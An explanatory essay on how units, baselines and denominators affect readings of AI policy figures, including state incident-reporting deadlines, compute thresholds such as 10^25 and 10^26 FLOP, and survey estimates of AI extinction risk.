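# How the choice of units, baselines and comparisons changes the way AI figures are read in policy debates

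## How units, baselines and comparisons change a reading

Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) policy rely on figures such as the computing power used to build a model or the electricity that data centres use. Whoever presents a figure chooses a unit, may divide a total by something, and often sets the result beside another number. Since the early 1980s psychologists, joined later by marketing researchers, have run experiments that change how a quantity is presented while holding the quantity itself fixed, and people's judgments have often changed with the presentation. Most of those experiments concern diseases, dishwashers and snacks, but figures in AI policy involve the same choices, as two deadlines in American state law illustrate.

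New York and California both require "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful AI models, to tell a state office about any "critical safety incident", roughly a grave failure involving one of those models. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours to do so, according to the text in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). California's SB 53 gives them 15 days, according to the copy of the statute on the legal-research site Counsel Stack. Because one deadline is in hours and the other in days, New York's is the larger number, even though 72 hours is only 3 days and California's window is five times as long.

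A unit is the measure a quantity is counted in, here hours or days, and a baseline is the value a figure is compared with. New York's 72-hour deadline looks strict compared with California's 15 days, but lenient compared with the 24 hours both laws allow for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident counts also need a denominator, which is what a count is divided by, such as the number of people or years. California's emergency office must publish a yearly report with aggregated information on incidents from January 2027, and New York's office must do so from January 2028. If one of those reports gives a total of, say, 50 incidents, a legislator will want to know how many developers and models they came from, but neither statute specifies a denominator.

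Summaries of the two laws differ in whether they compare the time windows or leave readers to convert hours to days. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls California's window the longer one. *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, calls New York's 72 hours significantly shorter and adds that the timeline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations. A table in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists "72 hours" and "15 days" in adjacent columns without comparing them. It also lists a 24-hour rule for California alone, though the New York text as revised in April 2026 has one too.

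| | New York (RAISE Act) | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline as enacted | 72 hours | 15 days |
| In hours | 72 | 360 |
| In days | 3 | 15 |
| The clock starts when the developer | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief that it has | discovers the incident |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Converting the deadlines to the same unit does not make them fully comparable, because they run from different events. Suppose engineers find log entries on a Monday that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the company confirms it ten days later. New York's deadline falls on that Thursday, day 3. If "discovering" means finding the log entries, California's deadline falls on day 15, 12 days after New York's. If it means confirming the incident, California's deadline falls on day 25, 22 days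 after New York's. Describing California's deadline as "five times as long" is accurate only on the first reading.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment on how figures are presented changes the baseline but not the units. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, one in which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.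 Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain programme.

This is a framing effect, a change in judgment caused by presenting the same information differently. Tversky and Kahneman explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people value uncertain outcomes. In this account, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less than the one before, so going from $10 to $20 feels like more than going from $110 to $120. The wording supplies this reference point, or baseline, without stating it. With "saved", the reference point is 600 dead, so 200 certain survivors are a solid gain and the chance of 400 more adds comparatively little. With "die", the reference point is nobody dead, and a certain loss of 400 looks bad enough to make the gamble attractive.

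The framing effect has held up, but at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports a standardised effect size of about 0.60, close to the 0.61 found in a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. For a choice between two options, 0.61 is roughly the gap between 35 and 65 per cent, or 30 percentage points, compared with 50 points among the students in 1981.

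The two classic wordings may not give readers the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400. A reader may take it to mean at least 200, and may take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case the two groups were judging different programmes. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, notes that in most earlier studies the effect disappeared once both options were fully described. An experiment that DeKay and a colleague published in 2024 found otherwise, but the key comparison included only 97 people. DeKay therefore repeated it with 1,697 American adults and four scenarios (an infectious disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire), and the effect persisted. So wording seems to affect choices by itself, though part of the classic result comes from what the sentences leave out.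 A briefing can avoid that omission by giving both numbers, for example that a filter stops 980 of every 1,000 harmful requests to a chatbot and lets 20 through.

### Months, years and the size of the unit

People tend to see a difference as larger when it is given in a unit that yields bigger numbers. Pandelaere, Briers and Lembregts (2011) call this the unit effect in *How to Make a 29% Increase Look Bigger*. They found that people rated the gap between warranties of 84 and 108 months as bigger than the gap between warranties of 7 and 9 years, although the two gaps are equal.

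*Fooled by numbers* (Pandelaere, 2011), an article for trial lawyers by the team's first author, gives the results of their second study, in which participants saw prices and quality scores for three home cinema systems. The most expensive system cost €50 more than the cheapest and scored half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 50 points higher on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It was chosen by 16 per cent of participants who saw the short scale and about 45 per cent of those who saw the long one. In a third study, disguised as a thank-you gift, students leaving the laboratory could take an apple or a candy bar. They took the apple more often when the experimenter gave the energy content in kilojoules (247 for the apple, 1,029 for the candy bar) than in kilocalories (59 and 246).

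The unit effect is useful to know about because a very light reminder removed it. In the fourth study, people said whether they would pay extra to receive an online purchase "31 days" or "one month" sooner. Beforehand, they had rated various stretches of time as short or long. Those who had rated them only in the unit used in the later offer were more willing to pay for 31 days than for one month. Among those who had rated some in days and some in months, the difference disappeared. Pandelaere is cautious about this result because each person saw only one version of the offer. The reminder closed the gap between the groups, but the experiment couldn't show which judgment people settled on, and they may still have been thinking in days.

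Giving a figure in two units is good advice, but it does not always work. *The Quantity Framing Effect*, a conference poster by Monnier and Thomas (2021), compared "perceptual" units, which appeal to experience, with standard ones. People would pay more for a product described in perceptual units. The bias remained when they later saw both units and could revise their price, and it appeared in a further study of 310 people even though the standard unit was equally prominent.

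Schley, Lembregts and Peters (2017), in *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect*, found the unit effect in three studies when people saw the options together, and found it weaker when people saw them one after another. Their explanation is that people who compare options directly ignore whatever the options share, including the unit, and so compare only the numbers, such as 900 with 700 or 9 with 7. Cadario (2016), in *Is bigger always better?*, reproduced the effect with the carbon emissions shown in car advertisements and reported that highly numerate people may be more prone to it.

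In some settings, people also prefer familiar units to bigger numbers. Lembregts and Pandelaere argued in *Are All Units Created Equal?* that people have default units for many attributes, which balance small numbers against precision. A product looked better when its good points were given in the default unit, even when that made the number smaller. The advantage came from a feeling of ease, and Lembregts (2015) reports in *Fooled by Numbers* that the advantage disappeared when people could attribute that feeling to background music. It was more likely when people judged one product alone. When they compared products, they could again favor the larger number.

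A comparison table in a policy brief shows readers the options side by side. Suppose an amendment would cut California's 15-day deadline to 10 days. In hours, that is a cut from 360 to 240. Both are a one-third reduction, but if the unit effect carries over from warranties to statutes, the version in hours will look like the bigger concession. The enacted deadlines of 72 hours and 15 days pose a different and less studied problem, because the options in Pandelaere's comparisons shared a unit. Few people who stop to think will misjudge which of those deadlines is longer, but readers who skim a column of numbers might.

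### Deaths per hundred, deaths per ten thousand

Denominator neglect, also called ratio bias, is the habit of judging a proportion by its top number and paying too little attention to the bottom one. Kimihiko Yamagishi demonstrated it in a 1997 study, which *How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes and builds on. Yamagishi gave people death rates for well-known causes and asked them to rate how risky each was, varying both the rate and whether it was given as deaths per 100 people or per 10,000. People gave higher ratings to rates per 10,000, where the count on top is larger, whatever the true rate. They rated cancer as riskier when it killed "1,286 out of 10,000" than when it killed "24.14 out of 100", although the second rate equals 2,414 out of 10,000 and is nearly twice as high.

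The effect can also change decisions. In a study that Bonner and Newell cite, people considering a medical treatment accepted a risk of death of up to 37.1 per cent when they saw deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6 per cent when they saw deaths per 1,000.

Bonner and Newell then tested whether time works as a denominator in the same way. Forty-eight Australian undergraduates rated eleven causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25, once with deaths per day and once, a week apart, with deaths per year. All eleven causes scored higher in the yearly form, even though the rates were equivalent, such as 100 cancer deaths a day and 36,500 a year. The difference was modest, averaging 14.53 against 13.23, and 18 of the 48 students leaned the other way. An earlier study had found that "every day" made a risk feel greater than "every year", but its descriptions mentioned only "a significant number"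 of people. When a description gives an actual count, most readers appear to respond more to the count than to the time period.

The yearly incident reports will raise this choice. Fifty incidents a year is about one a week, or five per developer if ten developers report. Bonner and Newell's evidence suggests that most readers will find the annual total the most alarming version, and an office is also most likely to print that one. Probabilities of rare AI disasters raise the same problem, especially when they are written as "1 in X", where the numerator is always 1.

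In *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision*, Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues (2026) found that most of their respondents in Japan in April 2023 overestimated the risks of infection and death. Recent infection statistics lowered those estimates when presented as percentages, but not when presented as counts. A case count is little help to someone who has to work out the size of the population unaided.

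### A number with nothing beside it

A number hardly affects people's decisions if they have no way to judge whether it is good or bad. The behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee named this idea the evaluability hypothesis in a 1996 paper. In one of Hsee's experiments, people said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but when each person saw only one, the intact book drew higher offers. People can tell that a torn cover is a defect without a comparison, but they need to see a second dictionary to judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot.

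A known range can serve as a comparison in place of a second option. In Pandelaere's example, the gap between a four-year and a five-year warranty looks larger to people who know that such warranties run from three to six years than to people who believe they run from one to nine. One year is a third of the first range and an eighth of the second.

California's first incident report, like the dictionary judged alone, will have nothing to be compared with. There will be no total from a previous year, and no New York report will exist until 2028. If Hsee is right, readers will tend to pass over the total and react to whatever they can judge without a comparison, such as a vivid description of one incident. An office that wanted readers to consider the total would have to give them something to compare it with, even if only the number of models the law covers.

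Hsee's result is a reason to put figures side by side, because a figure alone may have no effect on readers. But Schley and colleagues found that the unit effect was strongest when figures were side by side. The sensible response is to make the comparison with both figures in the same familiar unit, and to give the other unit in a clause for readers who are used to it.

### Restating a figure and adding to it

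Figures have no neutral form, since a duration, for example, has to be given in some unit. These experiments also study different kinds of changes in presentation, so they don't justify the conclusion that every change is manipulation.

A change in how a figure is presented is an equivalent restatement if a reader can get from one version to the other by arithmetic alone, as with 84 months and 7 years, 72 hours and 3 days, or 1,286 in 10,000 and 12.86 in 100. If the reader needs another fact, the change adds or removes information. For example, "50 incidents among ten developers" adds the number of developers to "50 incidents", and "72 hours, a fifth of what California allows" adds a comparison with California's limit to "72 hours".

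When two groups of readers judge equivalent restatements differently, there has been an error in reading, though it is seldom clear from the experiments which group to trust. Added information can change a judgment without any such error. The Japanese respondents who lowered their estimates after seeing infection percentages were correcting a mistake, and a critic who called the percentages "framing" would have been defending the mistaken estimates.

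Restating a figure can still have a large effect on readers, and a hostile writer has many ways to do it. Pandelaere, advising lawyers on a case of alleged racial bias in hiring, points out that a 1.5-in-20 chance of a job is 50 per cent higher than a 1-in-20 chance. If the same figures are given as chances of rejection, they become 18.5 in 20 and 19 in 20, a difference of under 3 per cent. All of these numbers are correct, and a reader could derive any of them from the others, but most readers will not.

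Adding information creates a risk of selective comparison. A supporter of New York's deadline who wants it to sound moderate can cite the 24-hour rule, and an opponent who wants it to sound harsh can cite California. Both comparisons are true and give the reader information that "72 hours" alone does not. Either can still mislead if the writer omits an equally relevant baseline that points the other way. Experiments on equivalent wordings cannot settle which baseline is relevant, because that depends on what the reader is trying to decide.

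It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI policy. Most of the studies concern shopping or health, many used students, and none used an AI figure. Tversky and Kahneman did observe their reversal among university faculty and physicians, so expertise alone does not guarantee protection against it. But a legislator with staff and a week to read a bill is in a different position from a student filling in a questionnaire, and whether officials are affected to the same degree needs to be studied separately.

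## Setting and reading a compute threshold

The European Union uses the figure 10^25 FLOP to decide which AI models bring its heaviest duties for developers, but few readers can convert that figure into a more familiar quantity. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply.

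For a language model, the total depends mostly on the model's size and how much text it processes in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for many such models: 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission chose compute partly because it combines size and data in one number, which avoids the need for a separate threshold for each.

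### The thresholds and their legal status

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the model's risks to society at large. The threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments to the Act (European Commission, *Article 51*).

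The guidelines add two lower triggers. A model probably counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission had first proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the smaller models on its reference list came from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. Under the second trigger, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

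In the United States, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California used the same number in SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and New York then adopted it too.

| Law or document | Threshold | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; notice to the Commission | In force |
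| Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video generation | Duties on documentation and copyright | In use, not binding |
| Commission guidelines, modified models | One third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a developer's duties | In use, not binding |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; for clusters, 10^20 operations per second | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
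| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's | In force from 1 January 2027 |

### Twenty-five against twenty-six

In the unit-effect experiments, a difference looked larger when its unit produced bigger numbers. Powers of ten probably make differences look smaller. The exponents in the European and Californian thresholds differ by only one, but reaching California's takes ten times as much compute. The experiments used ordinary numbers, so we can only guess how badly readers misjudge exponents. The simplest safeguard is to write "ten times" next to the two figures.

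Copying can also garble exponents. A superscript often disappears when someone pastes text from a PDF, which turns 10^25 into 1025. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* has "10°26", with a degree sign. A modern AI chip does 1,025 operations in about two trillionths of a second, so that figure is clearly too low to be the real limit, but a reader who doesn't know the field may not be able to work out the intended number.

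Writing a threshold as a power of ten makes it look more precise than the estimates compared with it. The European Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30 per cent. If a company reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so it could be below or above the 10^25 threshold.

### Totals and speeds

FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, is the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. It relates to FLOP as litres per minute relate to litres. Many writers use "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, so the two terms differ only in whether the last letter is capitalised.

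Specialist work sometimes confuses total operations with operations per second. In an appendix, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) describes compute thresholds as often measured in "floating-point operations per second (FLOPS)" and then lists 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, which are totals. Nvidia's H100, a chip that policy papers often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of just under 10^15 FLOP/s, so a cluster running at 10^25 FLOP/s would need about 10 billion of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The error doesn't affect the appendix's argument, but a drafter who copied the definition into a bill would set a limit hundreds of times beyond the capacity of all existing hardware.

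Some thresholds are speeds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that Executive Order 14110 also covered computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second whose chips were linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second. This can be misread as a far lower bar than 10^26 operations, which is a total rather than a speed. A cluster that fast has about 100,000 H100s, and at half its peak speed it would perform 10^26 operations in 23 days.

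### Chips, days and dollars

The Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating training compute from hardware records:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. For an H100 the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent, which comes to about 5 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. The same formula run backwards converts the EU threshold:

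- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (5 × 10^14 FLOP/s) = 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 5.6 million chip-hours.
- 5.6 million chip-hours ÷ 10,000 chips = about 556 hours, or 23 days.
- 5.6 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = about $11 million.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations equals 56 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running for 23 days, and would cost about $111 million. The European Commission's threshold of 10^23 would cost about $111,000, and the 10^22 it first proposed about $11,000.

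These conversions depend on the type of chip, its utilisation and its rental price, assumed here to be $2 an hour. At 30 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes 9.4 million chip-hours and costs about $19 million. On Nvidia's older A100, which the Commission rates at 300 trillion FLOP/s, it takes about 18.5 million chip-hours. Unlike converting hours to days, converting FLOP to dollars therefore requires extra facts, which go out of date as chips improve.

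The dollar figure is also much less than the cost of developing a model. It leaves out salaries and data, and the Commission does not count every operation a company pays for. Providers must include the compute they use to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discard. They may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of a larger parent model from which they distil a smaller one. A report can fairly describe 10^25 FLOP as "about $11 million in chip rental, at $2 an hour", but not as "an $11 million model".

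### A fixed number and a moving frontier

Training runs have been growing several-fold a year, so a fixed compute threshold in a statute is a less lasting standard than it looks. In the data used by Kumar and Manning (2025) in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold was a fifth of that figure, and California's was double. The paper's median forecast has two models passing 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The EU's threshold is 1 per cent of that figure, and California's is 10 per cent.

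Out-of-date comparisons can mislead readers about whom a law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, published after the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold and that it is "several orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) above current training runs. Kumar and Manning had already reported two public models above 10^26 in April 2025. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. That is possible even if no model above the threshold is finished, because SB 53 also covers developers who have started training one. But it is hard to see how that many companies would have started if the threshold were hundreds of times larger than any current run.

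A count of models helps a legislator estimate a regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning forecast the counts by projecting how much computing power the industry will have, estimating the share that goes into training released models, and dividing that share among large and small models as it was divided from 2017 to 2023.

| | April 2025, counted | End of 2026, forecast | End of 2028, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
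| Models above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | not given | 15 (6 to 29) | 15 (7 to 35) |

The figures in brackets are 90 per cent ranges. The medians are probably too low, because the underlying database lists only notable models. They also differ from the number of models that either law covers, because some models never reach the European or American market, some generate only images, and some companies that modify existing models may have duties of their own.

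The first two rows are running totals, while the last counts only one year's releases. The same forecasts imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 alone, so the like-for-like comparison is 48 with 15. Comparing 165 with 15 would wrongly suggest that a threshold tied to the frontier would cut the regulator's work to a tenth or less.

Readers may also take "165 models" to mean 165 regulated companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of such models as "a handful of companies", though it added that this could change. A briefing that gives the number of models should also give the number of developers.

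### Thresholds that move with the frontier

The third row describes a frontier-relative threshold, which applies to any model within some distance of the largest training run so far. This keeps the caseload steady, but developers cannot be sure whether their models are covered, because that depends on what their competitors have trained. A model could also drop out of scope when a rival trains a bigger one, even though the model itself has not changed. Kumar and Manning say the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the compute that went into it or from its distance to the frontier. If a certain level of capability is enough to help someone build a weapon, it remains enough after better models arrive.

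The EU's 10^25 threshold stands in for a relative standard. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission says it does not read this as a fixed level. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Ansari reports that one group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10^26. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

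The Commission's one-third rule for modified models is also relative, with the original model's compute as the denominator. Suppose a company spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about $5.6 million of chip time, on adapting a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is 10 per cent of the original, so the company takes on no new duties. If the original developer has not disclosed its figure and the company cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model already classed as posing systemic risk. The same modification then exceeds the threshold. A summary that says only "one third" omits the denominator, which in this example determines whether the company takes on new duties.

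### Compute costs and company revenue

California and New York use both compute and revenue thresholds. Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Saying that the law "applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue" leaves out smaller frontier developers, which must still publish basic transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.

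Earlier drafts used the cost of compute. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, describes a threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing. With the assumptions used above, a run of exactly 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than $1.80 an hour. At $1.50, the run would cost $83 million and would have fallen outside the bill. As chips get cheaper, a cost test therefore exempts larger runs, while a fixed FLOP threshold covers more models.

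New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, also had a $100 million test. A "large developer" was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than that in total on compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It adds that a $5 million trigger applied to distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from a frontier model's output. The 2026 amendment narrowed the group of large developers by replacing the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

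New York's old $100 million threshold applied to spending on compute, while the new $500 million threshold applies to a year's income from everything a company sells, so the fivefold increase doesn't mean the test is five times as lenient. A company with $400 million in revenue that had spent $200 million on compute was a large developer under the old test but is not under the new one. The new test also covers a company the old one did not, with $600 million in revenue and $90 million spent on compute, provided that one of its models is above 10^26 operations.

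The main argument for using revenue is that it indicates which companies can afford to comply. SB 53's preamble mentions "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and the yearly review must keep the category of large developers limited to "well-resourced" ones. Revenue is also already in a company's accounts, whereas SB 1047 would have left each developer to assess a market price for its own training run. The weakness is that investors can fund a very large training run at a company that sells almost nothing. The legislature partly acknowledges this in the same preamble, which says that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

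These triggers probably bring different things to a legislator's mind. Like the 10,000 entries of a dictionary seen alone, "10^26 operations" is hard for most people to judge. "$100 million of compute" suggests a major industrial project, and "$500 million in revenue" suggests a big company that can afford lawyers. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 quotes a statement that gives the 10^26 threshold and then says that the companies concerned "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models. The dollar figure helps readers picture who is covered, as long as they don't mistake it for the legal test.

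### Proposals for international treaties

Thresholds vary far more in treaty proposals than in legislation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that give figures: one from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), and one each from Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The conversions in this table use the same assumptions as before for totals and an H100's peak speed for clusters.

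| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP ($11 million) | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP ($1.1 million) | 10^22 FLOP ($11,000) | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP ($1.1 billion) | 10^25 FLOP ($11 million) | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (10,000) |
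| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP ($1.1 billion) | 10^25 FLOP ($11 million) | licence above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (100,000) |

The proposed training thresholds range from 10^22 to 10^27 operations, which looks like a modest disagreement if only the exponents are compared. Renting the chips to reach them would cost from $11,000 to $1.1 billion. The range is this wide partly because the lowest threshold would only bring a training run under monitoring, while the highest would prohibit it. Even so, the thresholds for bans alone differ by a factor of a thousand.

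"16 H100s" is the only limit in the table that someone without training could picture, as two eight-chip servers. It is also consistent with the same proposal's other figures. Sixteen H100s would need about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about four years to reach the ban at 10^24. But the H100 will become outdated, so a treaty that names it would need a rule for converting newer chips into H100 equivalents.

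Limits on computing speed are easier to judge when they come with a description of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten describe 100 H100s, equivalent to 10^17 FLOP/s, as fitting in a 12-metre container with no conspicuous cooling equipment outside. A site with 10,000 H100s, or 10^19 FLOP/s, draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that satellites can usually spot. The exponents differ by only 2, but an inspector would struggle to find the smaller site.

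### Why regulators use FLOP anyway

The best argument for FLOP is that a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Companies reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to tell it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities look for dangers people have already thought of. Ansari makes the more practical point that large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, and chips whose sale governments can restrict.

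The main objection to a compute threshold is that a count of operations is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy". One of its examples is a model that only transcribes speech, which can exceed 10^23 FLOP without being general-purpose. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute. A fixed threshold can therefore come to include ordinary models as they grow, while missing capable small ones. Distillation makes it easier for capable small models to stay below the threshold, because the Commission does not count the larger model's compute towards the smaller model's total.

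Regulators also have to take the compute figures that developers report largely on trust. Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical check on them.

These objections would nearly rule out a compute threshold as a measure of danger, but they matter less when it only decides which developers have to answer further questions. In the EU, the answers can change how a model is classified. A developer that used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below that line as posing systemic risk. California's law is more rigid because the Department of Technology can only recommend a different definition to the legislature.

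## Asking experts and the public for a probability

Figures for the chance that AI will one day kill everyone come from asking people, because nobody can count that chance the way a developer counts the operations in a training run. The answers depend heavily on elicitation, the way people are asked for a probability. Whoever writes the questionnaire picks the unit and sometimes supplies a baseline, and these choices shape the figure before a policymaker sees it.

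### One in 20, or one in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) compares the forecasts of specialists in fields such as AI with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the AI specialists gave 3 per cent and the superforecasters 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much.

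The institute also put the questions to 912 college graduates recruited through an online survey platform. Their median, or middle, answer was 5 per cent for extinction and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

The institute then surveyed the same people again, using a different form. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

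| Median answer | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | First answer ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A cost-benefit analysis that multiplies the chance by 8 billion lives would put expected deaths from AI at 160 million on the first form and about 270 on the second.

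Rewriting 5 per cent as 1 in 20 only changes the format, while a list of rare events adds information. The institute made both changes at once, so its result cannot show which one mattered. Separating the two effects would take four randomly chosen groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, 1 in X without examples, and 1 in X with examples. If the examples caused the change, answers would be much lower in both groups that saw them, whatever the format. Each person should answer only once, because asking again with a list of rare events may hint that the first answer was too high.

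The institute has done part of this work. Its research director, Ezra Karger, described a follow-up in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the team removed the least likely examples from the list, several respondents chose the new lowest number, so the examples determined at least their answers. Karger wasn't sure whether these people had no idea of the odds or just meant "as unlikely as anything you've shown me".

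Percentages may have a similar problem at the other end, because people mostly see them in forecasts of elections or rain, where the chances are substantial. Karger recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15 per cent.

The examples can improve people's estimates as well as bias them. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, the first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez moved to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of around 1 in 50,000. We can check an estimate about stings against death records, but there are none for extinction. The survey therefore gives no reason to prefer 1 in 30 million to 2 per cent, and it gives reason to distrust both as measures of what the graduates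 believed.

It is unknown whether specialists would be as easily swayed. A member of the institute's staff, replying to a critic in a personal capacity, thought they were probably less affected because most already had considered views, and said superforecasters were more used to reasoning about probabilities. That is plausible, but a smaller effect could still be large. If the second form cut the AI specialists' figure by a factor of only 1,000, their 3 per cent would become about 1 in 33,000. Karger said that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the form on either group.

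The superforecasters' and specialists' records on other questions also do not settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Seventeen years or thirty-four

A survey can ask when something will happen in two ways. It can fix the probability and ask for the year ("how many years until there is a 50 per cent chance?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers to both.

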